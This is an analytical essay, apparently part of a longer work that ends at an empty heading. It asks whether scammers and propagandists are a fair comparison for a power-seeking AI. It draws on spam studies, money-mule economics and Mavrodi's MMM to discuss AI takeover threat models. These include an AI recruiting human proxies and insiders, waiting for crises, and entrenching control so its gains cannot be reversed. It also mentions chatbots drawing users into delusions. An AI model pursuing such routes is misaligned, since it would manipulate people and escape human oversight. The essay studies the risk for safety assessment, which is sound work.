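# Are profit-seeking scams the wrong comparison for a power-seeking AI?

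## The argument from scams and the objection to it

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often consider a power-seeking AI, a system that pursues control over people, resources or institutions, either as an end or as a means to some other goal. Such a system would have no body, so in many scenarios it works through people. It uses mass outreach, which means contacting very many people in the expectation that a few will comply with its request. The request might be to send money, vote a certain way, pass on a message or grant access to a computer.

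Human deceivers have long practised mass outreach, so their record is an obvious place to look for evidence of what an AI could gain by it. People draw opposite lessons from that record. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to human survival, has pointed out that hackers and scammers already break into important systems, steal huge sums and blackmail people without being physically present. Elkus (2023), in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, cites the remark as part of a takeover story that he finds naive. A sceptic can also answer Ord from the same record, because scammers do not run countries despite all they have stolen.

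### The argument

In numbered premises, the sceptic's argument is this:

1. Outreach on a vast scale already exists. Scams and propaganda reach billions of people.
2. Some of the people whom it reaches always comply.
3. No scammer or propagandist has gained decisive power by this means. Decisive power is enough control that no rival, and no coalition of rivals, can reverse it.
4. Therefore an AI's outreach to people would have limited results too.

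*Risks from AI persuasion*, a long post on what persuasive technology might do to society, puts spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020 and guesses that worldwide spending on propaganda is tens of billions of dollars a year. Workers paid by the Chinese Communist Party write perhaps one in every 200 messages on Chinese social media. Despite this scale, the measured effects of persuasion are small. Political canvassing in the United States has almost no effect, the better-documented cases of propaganda shifted vote shares by a percentage point or two, and only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Most of the propaganda in those cases was light, some of it only minutes of television a week, so the figures do not show what heavier exposure would do. The post also argues that we should expect evolution to have made people resistant to manipulation,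 because our ancestors lived among people who tried to manipulate them, and those who fell for every stranger would have fared badly.

The argument is inductive. It treats scammers and propagandists as a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes are used to judge a new one, so it is only as strong as their resemblance to an AI.

Premise 3 also has a weakness. A search limited to people known as scammers will miss some of the successes, because historians tend to classify a man who sells worthless shares and goes on to win a throne or a ministry as something other than a swindler.

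### Four differences

The objection is that scammers and propagandists differ from a power-seeking AI in aim, time horizon, coordination and exposure to prosecution. Each of these differences could keep a scammer from gaining power even if mass outreach could lead to it.

A scammer wants money, and a propagandist usually wants a narrow political result, such as fewer votes for one candidate. If a victim works in a ministry, the scammer has no use for that fact once the victim has paid, and probably never asks about it. Someone running a fraud that pays within weeks also has no reason to place an ally in an institution and wait ten years for a promotion.

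Coordination matters because it lets gains accumulate. Separate crews compete for the same victims and do not pool their money, contacts or knowledge, whereas one AI system, or many copies of it, might act on a single plan. Finally, the threat of prosecution discourages scammers from growing. A conspicuous scammer attracts the police, so it makes business sense to stay small and keep moving.

The threat of prosecution separates scammers from AI systems less than it seems to. Nobody can imprison an AI system, but its developers can retrain it or shut it down, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) assumes that they would quickly do so if it openly followed goals of its own. The usual list of differences is also incomplete. For example, people may consult AI systems as trusted advisers. No scammer holds that position, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially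 absent mitigations* treats it as a main source of danger.

### When past cases are a guide

Forecasters have argued over how closely past cases must resemble a new one in debates about the "outside view", the practice of setting aside the details of one's own project and asking how similar projects turned out. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people had come to use the phrase for almost anything. He notes that it originally meant judging a new case by the overall record of earlier ones that are "similar in relevant respects". He roughly estimates that only a fifth of the uses he met still involved such a reference class. The others were extrapolated trends, deference to experts, or a feeling that some claim sounded too strange to be true, and the name lent them credibility that reference classes had earned. He would prefer that people say "analogy" when the sample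 is small and the resemblance loose.

A reviewer later objected that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful concept. Kokotajlo granted that a milder version of his advice was sensible but stood by the original. The dispute is largely about a word, since the reviewer also wanted speakers to explain what they mean by it.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky 2010) makes it clearer which respects are "relevant". Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from an experiment on students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Asking such students when they finished last time gives a better forecast than asking about their plans, because roughly the same forces are at work each time and the new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. He compares this to drawing one more ball from a barrel after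 many have been drawn. In cases unlike this, he sees "reference class tennis", where each person picks the reference class that supports the answer they already held. The economist Robin Hanson, whose forecasts Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that he had never meant to cut discussion short. Hanson sees the outside and inside views as lying on a continuum, and thinks people should compare how well grounded their abstractions are and how those abstractions have performed before.

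The estimated risk from mass outreach by an AI also depends on the comparison chosen. The rate of takeover is zero for email scams and low, but not zero, among founders of religions and revolutionary parties. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) raises the example of corporations, which is awkward for both sides. Corporations pursue goals, do things far beyond any individual's ability and seek power, and other organised groups have so far kept them more or less under control. A large company also plans years ahead, coordinates thousands of people and has little to fear from the police if it stays within the law, so of the four differences, only aim clearly remains. Grace acknowledges that companies consist of humans, who can rein them in, and that this may set them apart from AI.

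Whether scams are a good comparison for a power-seeking AI depends on why scammers haven't gained power. Suppose a thousand anglers spend a summer in boats on a lake and none of them lands on the island in the middle. Their experience is a warning to anyone who wants to row there if a current pushes boats away from the island, but not if the anglers simply stayed where the fish were. Similarly, scammers may have stayed out of power because it is hard to gain, or because they were pursuing money instead.

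### Five generic bottlenecks

People who defend the comparison with scams think generic bottlenecks stopped the scammers. These are obstacles that any agent faces when it works through people it has persuaded, whatever its aim. Elkus argues along these lines, using the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction", and his main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a handful of confidants and depended on informants to learn how Ukrainians would react. The informants told the spies what they thought the spies wanted to hear, and the spies did the same with their superiors, so Putin could not get accurate information even though he commanded a whole state.

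These obstacles fall into five groups, one of which is finding willing people. Most people ignore strangers, and the few who respond may have little to offer. Personal attention is scarce, because a canvasser or fraudster can hold only so many real conversations in a day. *Risks from AI persuasion* singles this out as a limit that AI could lift.

Keeping those people loyal is a separate problem, because agreeing once does not commit anyone for long. Recruits have their own interests and can turn the scheme to their advantage. Elkus mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick their management software into raising prices, and he imagines a power-seeking AI losing its money to swindlers.

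Secrecy also gets harder to keep with each recruit. If each one independently stays quiet with probability 0.99, a ring of 100 people remains secret with a probability of about 0.37, and a ring of 500 with a probability below 0.01. An agent can reduce this risk by telling recruits very little, but then their help is less useful.

Turning compliance into control is probably the least familiar of the five. If ten thousand people each send a scammer $500, the scammer gains $5 million but not command of an army, a court or a power grid. Grace stresses that an individual's power comes mostly from their place in society, meaning whether others employ, pay, elect or listen to them, and that people may decline to give an AI such a place.

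The remaining bottleneck is how incumbents react. Governments, armies, courts, banks and online platforms already hold power and can use it against a newcomer. Grace describes a possible world in which people soon develop much better "immune responses" to much better advertisements, and institutions could develop similar defences.

Ordinary scams test some of these bottlenecks much more than others. Bulk fraudsters have learned a lot about how hard it is to find willing people. They have learned almost nothing about turning compliance into control, because they don't attempt it, and incumbents treat them as a nuisance rather than a rival. So even if the bottlenecks are as general as their defenders believe, the evidence for some of them has to come from elsewhere. Elkus does not claim that friction decisively refutes takeover scenarios. His main example is Putin's misjudgment of Ukraine,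 but Putin had earlier gained control of Russia, also by working through other people.

### An efficient market for power

A stronger form of the point about incumbents comes from finance. In an efficient market, traders have already taken every easy profit, so a newcomer should not expect to find one. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, recounts a conversation in which a friend of the writer applied this to politics. The friend held that the market for power is mostly efficient too. On this view, a hacker can suddenly take control of a computer, but a society notices strange events, adapts to them and pushes back, even before anyone has explained them.

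The writer answered that dictators such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took over a state by working through other people, so an AI could pick a human proxy, or preferably several, and help them rise. One might object that dictators never fully ruled, since other people constrained them. The writer replied that they had enough control to get weapons and heavy industry built on their orders, including the atomic bomb under Stalin. Modern surveillance would also give a future dictator more control over disloyal subordinates.

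A more serious worry is that these men may have risen through luck, because of the times they lived in, and that nobody can reach such a position on purpose. The writer points out that Lenin failed for years until a war created an opening, and that an AI could wait as long. It could also back many proxies, drop those who stall and try to unsettle a society that looks stable. Few people consciously seek and plan for power, but a much larger share of dictators did, which suggests that the planning helped. The writer thinks an AI will find some recruits, because chatbots have already drawn some users into delusions. The writer concedes much of the friend's argument, agreeing that something like an efficient market for power has existed, but says it has failed against political geniuses in times of crisis.

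Commenters raised further doubts. One pointed out that evolution has honed human persuasion for a long time, unlike human mathematics, so an AI may find it harder to surpass people at persuasion. Another expected that if everyone gained access to better persuasion, more people would compete for power and it would be spread more evenly. A third asked what an AI would do after gaining power if it still needed humans to run civilisation.

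Dictators prove that a person can reach power through other people, but they are much poorer evidence of how often an attempt works. We can't infer how often ambitious people succeed from how many dictators were ambitious, and the writer admits that most ambitious people fail. Lenin and Hitler also led parties in public, which is very different from sending messages to strangers. But the friend's argument has a gap too. A market becomes efficient only because many traders look for bargains. If hardly anyone has tried to use mass outreach to become a ruler, competition has not eliminated the opportunity, which may or may not exist.

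### The test in probabilities

How much the scam record proves therefore depends on how many operators tried, and some simple arithmetic makes the dependence exact. Let *N* be the number of mass-outreach operations so far. Let *q* be the share of them that would try for power, and *s* the chance that a try succeeds, given that the route from outreach to power works. Any one operation then ends in power with probability *qs* and ends without it with probability 1 − *qs*. If the operations are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no success at all, although the route works, is

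(1 − *qs*)^*N*

If the route does not work, the chance of seeing no success is 1. By Bayes' rule, an observer who learns that nobody has succeeded should multiply the odds that the route works by (1 − *qs*)^*N*. A factor near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, while a factor near 0 nearly rules the route out. The table takes *N* = 1,000 and *s* = 0.05, and its last column shows how likely the route should now seem to an observer who started at 50%.

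| Share that tries, *q* | Expected number of tries | Chance of no success although the route works | Belief that the route works, from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% (no evidence) |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 0.61 | about 38% (weak evidence) |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 0.007 | about 0.7% (strong evidence) |

The same thousand failures can thus be no evidence or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on how many were serious tries. At *s* = 0.05, about 60 serious tries would bring the chance of no success down to 0.05. The number of messages does not enter the formula, so a gang that sends a billion emails and wants only money adds one operation to *N* but provides no evidence.

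The formula leaves out two things. One is that real operations are not independent. Scammers copy each other's scripts, use the same payment channels and face the same police, so a thousand operations may fail for one shared reason and amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing set no such condition. The argument here needs only a softer rule, that the more the cases have in common, the fewer independent trials they should count as.

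The argument also omits the difference between *s* for humans and *s* for a more capable agent. Suppose the human figure is 0.001. Then even with *q* = 0.1, the chance of no success in a thousand attempts is about 0.90, so a thousand failures are again weak evidence. An AI that plans better or waits longer might have a far higher *s* on the same route, depending on the bottlenecks. Obstacles that come from the deceiver's limited skill should shrink as skill grows, but those that come from the number of people who must keep a secret, or from the strength of an army, may keep *s* low for any agent.

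### Does everyone want power?

That leaves *q*, where the usual case for worrying about AI also matters for scammers. Much of that case rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means are useful for almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of it in 2012. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival, money and information are standard examples, and power more or less covers them all.

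If power helps with almost any goal, as instrumental convergence holds, it helps with getting rich. Powerful people can buy off the police, shut out competitors, and turn theft into taxation. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) describes that last step. "Roving bandits" who compete in stealing from a population soon leave little to steal. A bandit who settles down, monopolises the theft and calls it tax can end up better off, and so can his subjects. Money-seekers should therefore want power too. In that case *q* is not zero, and their long failure to get power is evidence against this route to it. An objector might give up instrumental convergence to avoid this result, but would then lose a main reason for expecting an AI to seek power.

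The solution is to distinguish wanting power from trying to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's statement: that power would help many agents reach their goals, and that many agents will pursue it. The second does not follow from the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Very few people seek power on that scale, and most would not enjoy having it.

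Scruples of this kind explain less about professional fraudsters, who have already set some of them aside. A better explanation is that fraudsters settle early and avoid risk. Grace uses one of her own goals to show that power can take too much effort and too many resources to be worth seeking. Control of the universe would in principle help her find romance, but it would take so much to get that nobody in her position would consider it as a step toward that goal. She adds that short-term goals give little reason to gather power. For example, a chess player who cares most about winning the timed game in progress should not stop to save up for better coaching.

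Forethought suggests that so few people attempt a global takeover largely because they are risk-averse about resources. An agent is risk-averse in this sense if each further dollar matters less to it than the one before, so that it would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. In an invented example, a fraudster has $1 million and values wealth by its logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. A bid for power offers a 5% chance of resources worth $1 billion and a 95% chance of ending up with $10,000. The bid is worth about $50 million on average, fifty times what the fraudster has. But on the logarithmic scale it scores 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.25, while keeping the $1 million scores 6. The fraudster wants power, as instrumental convergence predicts, but would not try to take it unless the chance of success exceeded 40%.

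The evidence on real offenders is mixed. Economists of law enforcement have commonly assumed that criminals respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, which under standard assumptions implies that they like risk. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, show that this inference does not hold once one accounts for unsuccessful crimes and the confiscation of proceeds. In an experiment with lotteries, *Prospects behind bars*, prisoners took fewer risks than other people when a gain was likely and more when they stood to lose. *When Opportunity Matters* reports that ex-prisoners in their first 16 weeks of freedom took more risks than prisoners did, so studies of prisoners may understate how much risk offenders accept. The prisoners' caution over likely gains fits the fraudster with a dependable income. Their risk-taking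 over losses suggests that a fraudster cornered by the police might be an exception and make a bid for power. Neither experiment tested the heads of large fraud organisations, whose choices matter most for *q*.

If the answer holds, the objector can accept instrumental convergence and still keep a low *q* for scammers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible result from decision theory. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes and finds that agents with most possible goals have some tendency to prefer more of it. But instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour best when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It predicts rather little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest cannot hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous. Human criminals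 live in a world like that, but a sufficiently capable AI might not.

But early satisfaction and risk aversion are not limited to humans, which weakens this answer. Forethought proposes training them into AI systems, and calculates that an AI with one such set of preferences would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling everything. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from the similar idea that some of what an AI wants may cost very little to provide. An easily satisfied, risk-averse AI would pass up most chances of takeover, much as the fraudster does, unless success was almost certain. The difference in aim between a scammer and an AI therefore depends on what the AI's training produces and on how good its chances look.

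Even a large number of ordinary scams, then, includes few serious attempts, so better evidence has to come from deceivers who were more like a power-seeking AI. Bulk email fraud is the baseline, since it differs from such an AI in all four ways. The Russian investment scheme MMM and the ventures of the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui had a different aim, as fraud victims became political followers. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia test coordination and protection from the law, the Unification Church tests a horizon of decades, and Russian influence campaigns test political aims without the fear of arrest. The False Dmitry, an impostor who took the Russian throne, wanted power itself. Whoever planted a backdoor in the free software package XZ Utils spent years patiently working on a few people. When AI systems do the outreach themselves, the deceiver is no longer human.

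## Bulk email fraud: which limits come from wanting money

Some limits on bulk email fraud come from wanting quick money, while others would apply to anyone who works through strangers. Computer scientists studied the business closely between 2008 and 2012, so we can consider each limit separately.

### From message to sale

Storm was a botnet, a large set of other people's computers that criminals had infected with malicious software and controlled over the internet. In the spring of 2008, its operators were using it to send emails that advertised an online pharmacy or were meant to infect more computers. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) counted how many recipients did what the operators wanted. A few master servers issued orders, and intermediate machines relayed them to the ordinary machines that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight machines of their own,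 which then served as relays, and rewrote the orders passing through so that the links in the emails led to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. Recipients got no more spam than they would have otherwise.

| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Greeting-card emails | April Fools' emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Messages delivered (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
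| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| People who complied | 28 tried to buy | 316 ran the program | 225 ran the program |
| Compliance per address targeted | 1 in 12.4 million | 1 in 265,000 | 1 in 178,000 |

"Delivered" here means that a mail server accepted the message. Spam filters then discarded an unknown number of these messages. The figure of 28 pharmacy sales is slightly generous, because the copied shop showed an error page at the checkout and nobody paid. CCIED's project web page, *Spamalytics*, also warns against applying the study's rates to other campaigns.

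Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages at the time. At that price, the pharmacy campaign would have cost nearly $28,000, or about $1,000 per attempted purchase. Advertising pills this way could be profitable only for someone who sent mail far more cheaply, such as the owner of a botnet.

The emails that did not ask for money did much better. They posed as electronic greeting cards and asked the recipient to run a program. People were about 47 times as likely to run it as to try to buy pills, and about 69 times as likely around April Fools' Day. Running the program gave Storm's operators access to the computer, so each person who complied added to the machines they could use. Nearly 76,000 infected machines contacted the researchers' eight relays during the study. The operators used such machines to send spam and, occasionally, to knock websites offline. Someone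 with another aim might have used them differently, although controlling tens of thousands of home computers is far less than controlling a government or an army.

These figures are now out of date. Much bulk fraud has since moved from pill advertisements to long conversations, as in industrial-scale romance and investment fraud, and AI systems can do some of the talking. The Green Sheet (2025), a trade magazine for the payments industry, lists AI-generated customer interactions and counterfeit credentials among criminals' tactics. A conversation costs much more than an email, so a fraudster has to decide which replies are worth pursuing.

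### When a reply is worth answering

In advance-fee fraud, the fraudster promises a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of such emails catalogued on one website mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country. This is odd, because many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, and fraudsters could claim to be writing from anywhere.

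Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains the fraudster's far-fetched story as a way to avoid false positives, meaning people who reply but never pay. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply leads to days of correspondence, and most people who reply to a believable letter will become suspicious before they send any money. A far-fetched story puts these people off at the start, so the fraudster spends effort only on the few who are likely to pay.

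The mathematics is short. Let *C* be the cost of following up one reply, *V* the amount that a successful follow-up brings in, and *p* the chance that this person pays. The expected profit is *pV* − *C*, which is positive only if

*p* > *C*/*V*

Herley writes the threshold as *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is the gain after costs, which is equivalent to *C*/*V*. A fraudster who can rank replies by how promising they look should start at the top and stop when the chance of payment falls to this threshold. If a follow-up costs $20 and a victim pays $2,000, the fraudster stops at 1%. If an agent wants accomplices and values each at $100,000, then at the same cost it stops at 0.02%, or one success in 5,000 conversations, so it will answer thousands of people whom the fraudster would drop.

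The change of aim also affects which story works best. In this invented example, a far-fetched letter and a plausible one go to the same mailing list, and the sender answers every reply:

| | Far-fetched letter | Plausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 10,000 |
| People who would comply | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of answering everyone, at $20 each | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit if each success is worth $2,000 | $8,000 | −$160,000 |
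| Profit if each success is worth $100,000 | $498,000 | $1,800,000 |

A fraudster should send a far-fetched letter, but someone recruiting accomplices should send a plausible one, so the absurdity of scam emails is poor evidence about how an AI seeking accomplices would write. Fraudsters may also intend part of the low response to their emails.

Herley did not test the model on fraudsters' accounts, and fraudsters may mention Nigeria partly because they copy each other's letters. His description of the ideal victim as gullible is also disputable. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post about his paper, cites linguistic research on these letters according to which the victims were mostly well-educated Westerners, including professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. The stopping rule still holds, because it requires only that the story repel people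 who would not pay. But if the research is right, even crude letters deceive some people in responsible positions.

### How far a larger prize carries

The rule supports the objector because it shows that a money-seeker gives up on people a power-seeker would pursue. How much this matters depends on how rare useful accomplices are. In Herley's model, whether an attack is worthwhile depends roughly on the gain multiplied by the share of suitable people in the population, so a prize fifty times as large only makes up for targets being up to fifty times as rare. Anyone with savings can lose $2,000 to a fraudster. An accomplice worth $100,000 probably needs unusual access or skill and the willingness to use it for a stranger, so such people could easily be more than fifty times as rare.

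When potential victims become rarer, the number of successful frauds falls by a larger factor. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the share of people who would pay falls from 10% to 1%. The share of the population that the fraudster successfully defrauds then falls from 8.18% to 0.34%, a 24-fold drop. This happens because the people who would pay become harder to tell apart from everyone else, so the fraudster has to ignore a larger share of them.

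Long searches also require capital. Herley considers a fraudster with $10,000 who spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. This fraudster has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. If the agent seeking accomplices succeeded once in 5,000 attempts on average, also at $20 each, it would spend $100,000 on 5,000 conversations and still have a 37% chance of finding nobody. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about $300,000. A patient agent with reserves could afford this, but a fraudster who needs money from each victim to reach the next could not, so the time horizon matters here as well as the aim.

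Fraudsters also have trouble learning whom to approach. Recognising a good prospect takes many examples of past successes, which nobody has when victims are rare. Criminals have no reason to pool their data, as people in medicine or engineering would, because a rival who learns from them takes their victims. Many copies of one AI system could share everything they learned, which would ease this limit even if they were no better at persuasion.

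Defenders can counter fraud at little expense by pretending to be victims, as hobbyists known as scam-baiters already do to waste fraudsters' time. Herley calculates that when real victims are rare, these decoys can greatly reduce fraudsters' successes. In one case, a tenfold fall in the share of real victims cuts successes about 3,500-fold. A recruiter of accomplices would be at least as exposed to decoys, because a decoy recruit may be a police officer who learns the plan.

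The cost of a follow-up matters as much as the prize. If automation cut that cost from $20 to 20 cents, an ordinary fraudster with a $2,000 prize would pursue targets with as little as a 0.01% chance of success, which is lower than the power-seeker would accept at the old cost. Any deceiver with cheap labour would therefore gain some of the reach that the objection attributes to a different aim.

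### When the customer has already said yes

A scammer who persuades someone to pay earns nothing unless the money arrives. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the business behind spam from the first click to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases. One order for pills involved a web address registered in Russia, a server in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey and a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

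Most parts of this chain were easy to replace. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and a thousand hacked computers cost between $5 and $200, depending on where they were. Banks were much harder to replace. Three of them handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and a merchant who lost an account needed days or weeks to open another.

Visa and the owners of well-known brands soon targeted this weak point. The researchers shared the results of test purchases with an anti-counterfeiting group, and brand owners used them to complain to Visa. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a news site on cybercrime, sellers generally stopped using an account within a month of a complaint. The manager of one pharmacy sales programme wrote of a $25,000 fine for each web address that sold branded drugs. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012)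 followed 40 sales programmes over two years. They found that a focused campaign had devastated card sales of counterfeit software, while less careful action closed some pharmacy programmes and reduced the sales of others. Some sellers demanded photo ID to keep investigators out, and one advertiser complained that new customers then cancelled their orders.

Better emails would not have saved these sellers, because their customers had already decided to buy. But the limit depends somewhat on how badly people want to pay. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment under the Krebs article that sales drop about tenfold without card payments, because American shoppers won't use unfamiliar methods. He made an exception for ransomware victims, who are frightened enough to buy a payment voucher at the supermarket. Very strong persuasion might have a similar effect, and cryptocurrency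 has since given determined payers another way to bypass the banks. Card payments are still monitored, though, and The Green Sheet reports that banks must apply extra controls to merchants who sell medicines.

### Plenty of passwords, too few mules

Thieves who break into bank accounts face a related problem. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) starts by observing that United States banks must refund customers for unauthorised transfers. Banks can afford this only because they can usually reverse a transfer made with just a password. To keep the money, the thief needs a money mule, who receives it and sends it on in a way that nobody can undo. Many mules believe they have found a job working from home.

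Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, work through a theft of $9,000. The thief moves the money from the victim's account to a mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad, after showing identification and signing for it. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule, who is now $8,100 in debt. The thief has in effect robbed the mule, and used the victim's money only to make the job look genuine.

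Stolen passwords are plentiful compared with mules. One botnet collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days. Using passwords at that rate would have required about 300,000 mules a year, because most mules manage only one transfer before the bank notices. The network equipment company Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule. Thieves' choice of targets fits the view that getting money out is harder than stealing passwords. In 2007 the four largest American investment firms, which together managed over $4 trillion, attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. PayPal attracted 40%, although only $12 billion passed through it that year. Money is easier to get out of PayPal because the service exists to let strangers pay each other.

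The low prices of stolen passwords that Florêncio and Herley also cite are only asking prices in chat rooms full of cheats, and nobody had published an observation of an actual sale. Their argument covers American consumers, whereas small businesses had no such right to a refund and often lost more. Persuasion could ease the shortage of mules somewhat, since a more convincing job offer would recruit more of them. But each mule would last no longer, because the bank would still discover the fraud, reverse the transfer and stop the account from being used again.

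### What corresponds to the mule when the aim is control

A mule supplies a real name and account, which let a transfer stand that the bank would otherwise cancel. In a bid for control, the closest counterpart is an insider whose position makes an act valid, such as a general who can give an order that troops obey, a systems administrator who can grant access, or an official who can sign a contract. Sympathisers without such positions can't do these things, however many there are, just as passwords alone can't move money abroad. The counterpart of the bank is whoever can cancel the insider's act, such as a superior, an auditor or a court.

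If the analogy holds, a power-seeking AI that persuaded people very well would still be short of insiders, and would lose many of them soon after using them. Insiders might also betray it. Florêncio and Herley point out that a mule who receives too much money at once may decide to keep it. An insider has even better alternatives to cooperating, because an employer or government may reward them for reporting the approach.

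The analogy is weaker when it comes to extracting the gains. Stolen money is worthless to a thief while the bank can still reach it, but access to an institution can be useful where it is. An insider in a ministry can pass on its plans or delay a decision for years, and a court can't undo the leak of a secret to a rival. Insiders may also become more valuable over time if they are promoted, while a money mule is usually of no use after one transfer. Banks have had centuries of practice against fraud, and Florêncio and Herley suggest that the public is lucky that hackers turned to money, because the same hackers could do far more harm if they wanted destruction. That is a good reason to doubt that the limits on theft also limit other kinds of attack, though destroying an institution is much easier than running one.

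The two cases differ most in whether success makes the deceiver's gains harder to reverse. A thief who empties a thousand accounts has no more influence over refunds than one who empties a single account, and the bank can keep reversing transfers. Someone who gains control of offices may eventually control the ones that could reverse those gains, such as the court that hears the complaint or the police force that investigates it. Reversal is therefore a strong obstacle to the first few insiders, but it could fail suddenly if enough of them keep their positions.

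## MMM and Guo Wengui: frauds whose victims became political followers

Investment fraudsters, unlike bulk fraudsters, can still have a use for victims who have paid, because people who hold worthless shares may want the promoter to stay free and repay them. Sergei Mavrodi in Russia and Guo Wengui in the United States both gained political supporters this way. Mavrodi won a seat in parliament, and Guo announced a replacement for the government of China. So some fraudsters do seek political power, although neither man came close to decisive power.

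### The by-election of 1994

Mavrodi ran MMM, a company that sold shares to the Russian public and paid early investors with later investors' money. Estimates of the number of investors range from 5 to 10 million. Western newspapers reported that most investors recognised the scheme as a fraud but hoped to get out in time. MMM collapsed in July 1994 and cut its share price from 125,000 roubles to less than 1,000.

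Such schemes were legal in Russia at the time, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*, so the authorities jailed Mavrodi for tax evasion. He got out in October by collecting enough signatures to stand for the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. The seat was in Mytishchi, just outside Moscow, where the previous deputy had been shot dead. The terms of Mavrodi's release kept him inside the Moscow city limits, so he campaigned through television and stand-ins, with help from Vladimir Zhirinovsky's ultranationalist party.

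His main promise was that MMM would start paying investors again if he won, and he also offered to spend $10 million of his own money on the district. He was open about wanting the immunity that came with the seat. Nobody could arrest or investigate a deputy without the Duma's approval, and he told The Independent that he would probably be arrested if he lost.

Mavrodi beat 11 other candidates with nearly 27% of the vote, The Moscow Times' *MMM's Mavrodi Voted Into Duma* reported. Turnout was about 30%, so roughly 8% of the electorate, or 28,000 people, voted for him. The Moscow Times' *Duma Refuses to Approve Mavrodi* put the number of MMM shareholders in the district at 28,000 as well, while the local election commission had estimated 36,000. Shareholders alone could have elected him on either figure. The ballot was secret, so nobody knows how many of them voted for him, and the $10 million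 may have attracted other voters.

### What Mavrodi did with his seat

Within days of winning the election, Mavrodi stopped buying back MMM shares until the new year. The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Announces MMM Purges* reports that thousands of investors who had stood by him while he was in jail now called him a cheat. He told reporters he had little interest in politics and had run only to get out of prison and back to work.

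The Duma tried to keep Mavrodi out. In December only 88 deputies voted to confirm his election, far short of the 226 he needed, and most of those present did not vote either way. But the chamber's lawyers then found that its right to confirm new members was based only on custom, and several deputies warned against letting a majority overrule the voters. The speaker gave him his parliamentary card more than 11 weeks after the election, according to The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Accepted Into Duma*.

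Mavrodi visited the Duma once in his first year. He did not spend the $10 million, and blamed the Duma for delaying his confirmation. In July 1995 prosecutors wanted to try him for tax evasion and obstruction of justice, but the Duma had so far refused to lift his immunity, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Prosecutors Focus on Two Duma Deputies* (1995).

That autumn he founded the People's Capital Party for the December elections and claimed that it had millions of supporters. The Central Election Commission refused to register it because Mavrodi had promised that shareholders who joined the party would be compensated first. The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Wages 'War' As State Blocks Party* reports that he still needed 200,000 signatures within weeks and put his chance of being shut out at 99%. According to MoneyWeek, he lost his immunity in 1996. He went into hiding, and the police caught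 him in 2003. A court then sentenced him to four and a half years for fraud.

Prosecution drove Mavrodi to seek power, since he ran for office because he was already in jail. He is a counterexample to the objection that scams are the wrong comparison because fear of prosecution keeps scammers small and away from power. Valentina Solovyova, who had taken more than $200 million from investors in another Russian scheme, began collecting signatures for a Duma seat from her cell in 1995. Bosses of scam compounds in Southeast Asia have also acquired official titles. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but Mavrodi wanted only enough power to stay out of prison, and once he had it, he hardly used his seat.

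### Guo Wengui's government-in-waiting

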